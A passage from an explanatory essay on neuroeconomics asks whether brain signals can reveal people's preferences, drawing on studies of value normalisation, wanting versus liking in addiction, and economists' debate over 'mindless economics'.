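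The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa raised a good objection to one theory of this kind, in which people decide by whichever attribute varies most between the options. To know whether rent varies more than size, a person already needs a way to compare dollars with square metres. Counting wins avoids this problem because it needs only a ranking on each attribute. It is less clear how counting would explain the travel studies, in which trade-offs between parts of a journey continued to predict routes after a new metro line opened. People may well have stable exchange rates for familiar, repeated decisions but lack them for the decisions that trouble them most.

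### Signals that change with the menu

Even if the brain uses a scale, researchers may not be able to read it. In a 1999 experiment with monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to the same reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. A 2008 study by Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv judge that most of the evidence points to signals that depend on the alternatives.

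One simple rule that would produce this effect divides each option's value by the total value on offer:

signal for B = value of B / (value of B + value of the alternative)

If B is worth 4, its signal is 0.33 next to an option worth 8 and 0.67 next to an option worth 2. The option worth 2 would also produce a signal of 0.67 next to something worth 1. A researcher who saw 0.67 on both scans might conclude that the person liked the two options equally, when the person liked B twice as much. The researcher could correct for this if she knew the rule and everything the person was comparing. But then brain data would need corrections, as surveys do, and those corrections might also fail with a new menu.

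The rule predicts that a valuable third option will shrink the difference between the signals for the other two, and so make people worse at choosing the better of them. Kenway Louie and colleagues reported this effect in 2013, but Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce it in two experiments published in 2020, one of them a direct replication. The failure suggests that nobody yet knows the rule well enough to use it for corrections, though it doesn't show that neural signals are unaffected by the alternatives.

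Researchers can also shift people's preferences without changing what the options are worth, for example by drawing attention to one of them. Activity in the supposed value areas shifts too, so a scan taken afterward would agree with the altered choices. Hayden and Niv describe a deeper version of this problem. To show that a neuron tracks value and not just preference, a researcher would need a case where the two differ, and some other way to know the true value in that case.

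### Wanting and liking

Brain research has separated wanting from liking, a distinction that behaviour alone would probably not have revealed. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. The rats would not seek out food and would starve without help, but they still licked their lips as other rats do when researchers put sugar in their mouths. They seemed to like the sugar without wanting it. Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that addiction produces the opposite pattern, in which drugs strengthen wanting while liking stays the same or fades.

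If this is true of the smoker, she may crave her hundredth packet more than her first and enjoy it less. Her purchases would reveal the wanting, and so would a brain signal that researchers had identified by its correlation with choices, because wanting produces choices. A signal for liking would give the doctor different information, and perhaps support the smoker's wish to quit. It would still not measure what she prefers, because people also want things other than pleasure, as *The Neuroscience of Desire* points out. For example, someone may choose to run a marathon even though she expects to hate it.

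### What economists made of it

Economists had been arguing about brain data since before most of these experiments. In Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), *The Case for Mindless Economics*, two economic theorists attacked the idea that their field needed neuroscience. Bernheim, who shares many of their concerns, sets out the sceptics' reasoning with a little algebra. Let y be a person's choice, x the conditions that an economist observes, such as prices and taxes, and ω everything else:

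y = f(x, ω)

A neuroscientist looks inside f. The conditions produce brain activity z = Z(x, ω), and the activity leads to a choice y = Y(z, x, ω). Substituting the first into the second gives

f(x, ω) = Y(Z(x, ω), x, ω)

An economist who already knows how purchases respond to a tax learns nothing more about that response from Z and Y. She needs to choose between two theories of the brain only if they imply different responses, and then she can test them by watching what people buy.

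Critics replied that Gul and Pesendorfer won part of the argument by definition. In a 2006 post on Econlib, an economics website, one critic agreed that findings in one field can't contradict a field that studies something else, but said Gul and Pesendorfer took this too far. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that ordinary economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because it includes content that no choice procedure can reveal.

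In *The case for mindful economics*, the economist Colin Camerer answered with examples, including a 2005 study of ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. People who showed less of it also had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers extended this relationship to zero activity and predicted that people with damage to that area would score 0.85 on their measure. The patients' choices gave 0.82. One close match could be partly luck, but combined models have rarely faced this kind of test, in which researchers predict the behaviour of a new and very different group. Camerer notes that nobody had thought of studying those patients' attitudes to ambiguity until the scans suggested it.

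In another paper called *Neuroeconomics*, Harrison (2008) dismissed many of the field's claims as marketing and described what remained as "still all potential". Bernheim expected useful but modest contributions to forecasting. The sceptics' algebraic argument is weakest when nobody has observed choices under the conditions in question, and brain data might help in those cases. For example, millions of Americans had no health insurance at the time. Some may have weighed the cost and decided against it, while others may never have given it much thought. Both groups behaved alike at existing prices but might have responded differently to a large subsidy, and a measure of attention could have suggested which group was bigger.

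But Bernheim also warns that models have "no guarantee of greater stability at the neural level than at the behavioral level". Neuroscientists are like someone who has only a few of a computer program's subroutines. That person can't predict everything the program will do, as they could with the complete code, because the program may use different subroutines for a new kind of problem.

### Deciding which choices to trust

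Bernheim sees more promise in using brain evidence when a person's own choices conflict. Suppose a man chooses one option when he hears the alternatives described and another when part of the description is in writing. If he is blind, or a scan shows damage to the areas that process vision, it makes sense to trust the first choice. The scan shows that he lacked some of the information when he made the second choice, but it doesn't measure what he wants.

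Bernheim and Antonio Rangel apply this reasoning to addiction. One of the brain's dopamine systems seems to learn to forecast rewards from cues, such as the sight of a shop. Each time, it corrects its forecast by part of the surprise:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (reward − old forecast)

With α = 0.5 and a snack worth 4, the forecasts run 2, 3, 3.5, approaching 4 as the surprise disappears. Addictive drugs act on dopamine directly, so they produce a surprise signal however often the person has taken them. If the drug is also worth 4 but the surprise can never fall below 2, the forecasts run 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and keep rising. A real smoker's cravings don't grow forever, so the actual process must have some limit, but her forecast at the shop counter can still be too high after years of experience.

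At home, the smoker might gladly sign an agreement that stopped the shop from selling her cigarettes, but she would tear it up at the counter. Bernheim and Rangel would follow the choice she makes at home, because a faulty forecast is likely to have influenced her choice at the counter. This is a modest normative assumption. It resembles the inference about the woman who bet on tails after six heads, but it is harder to check. The analyst could compare that woman's belief with the true odds, whereas researchers here have to establish how rewarding the cigarette really is.

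### What still has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, which Armstrong has called black-box access. He contrasts this with white-box access, where the observer can also see the internal workings, and argues that white-box access still requires an assumption about which part of the system is the preference. Suppose a perfect scan shows that one area of the smoker's brain assigns a number to each option and another area selects the option with the highest number. The same wiring fits two descriptions. The numbers could be her wants, which seems the natural reading, or they could be her aversions, with the second area acting as a saboteur that picks what she most wants to avoid. As Bernheim puts it, brain regions "are not etched with such labels".

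The ambiguity appears in real data. Hayden and Niv report that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex become more active as value rises, others become less active, and most show no relationship. Here too, researchers need choices to tell which direction means "better". Hartner (2012), in *From Desire to Subjective Value*, notes that philosophers who use neuroscience to study moral motivation implicitly assume that beliefs and desires exist, which means they bring these categories to the data.

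Worley accepts that some assumption is necessary, but expects it to be smaller than those needed to infer preferences from behaviour, because a detailed model of the brain leaves less to guess. This is right for many mistakes. American tourists in London sometimes look left, as they would at home, and step in front of a car. Gul and Pesendorfer describe looking to the right as a strategy that may be unavailable to these tourists. Camerer prefers the psychologists' explanation, that looking left is a practised response that comes first and takes effort to suppress. If so, these accidents should be more common when people are tired or talking on the phone, and rarer with practice. Evidence of this kind can justify treating the step into the road as a mistake, and few people would dispute the remaining assumption that the tourists wanted to cross safely.

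Brain data might also help distinguish the two most likely explanations of the smoker's behaviour. Imagining that she has quit without anyone ever finding out should produce a strong positive response if she wants to be free of cigarettes, but little if she only wants to look respectable. A researcher would have to assume that her response to an imagined scene reflects what she wants. That is easier to defend than assuming she is honest in interviews, because a brain response would be harder for her to fake, though her beliefs and the researcher's description of the scene could still influence it.

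The assumption is much harder to defend when two working parts of a healthy brain promote different choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers. Camerer reports that people accepted more low offers when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area at the front of the brain. Perhaps they had wanted the money and the area had kept them from taking it, or perhaps they cared about fairness and the pulses stopped them from acting on it. The experiment shows that the area affects the choice, but not whether accepting or rejecting expresses what the person prefers.
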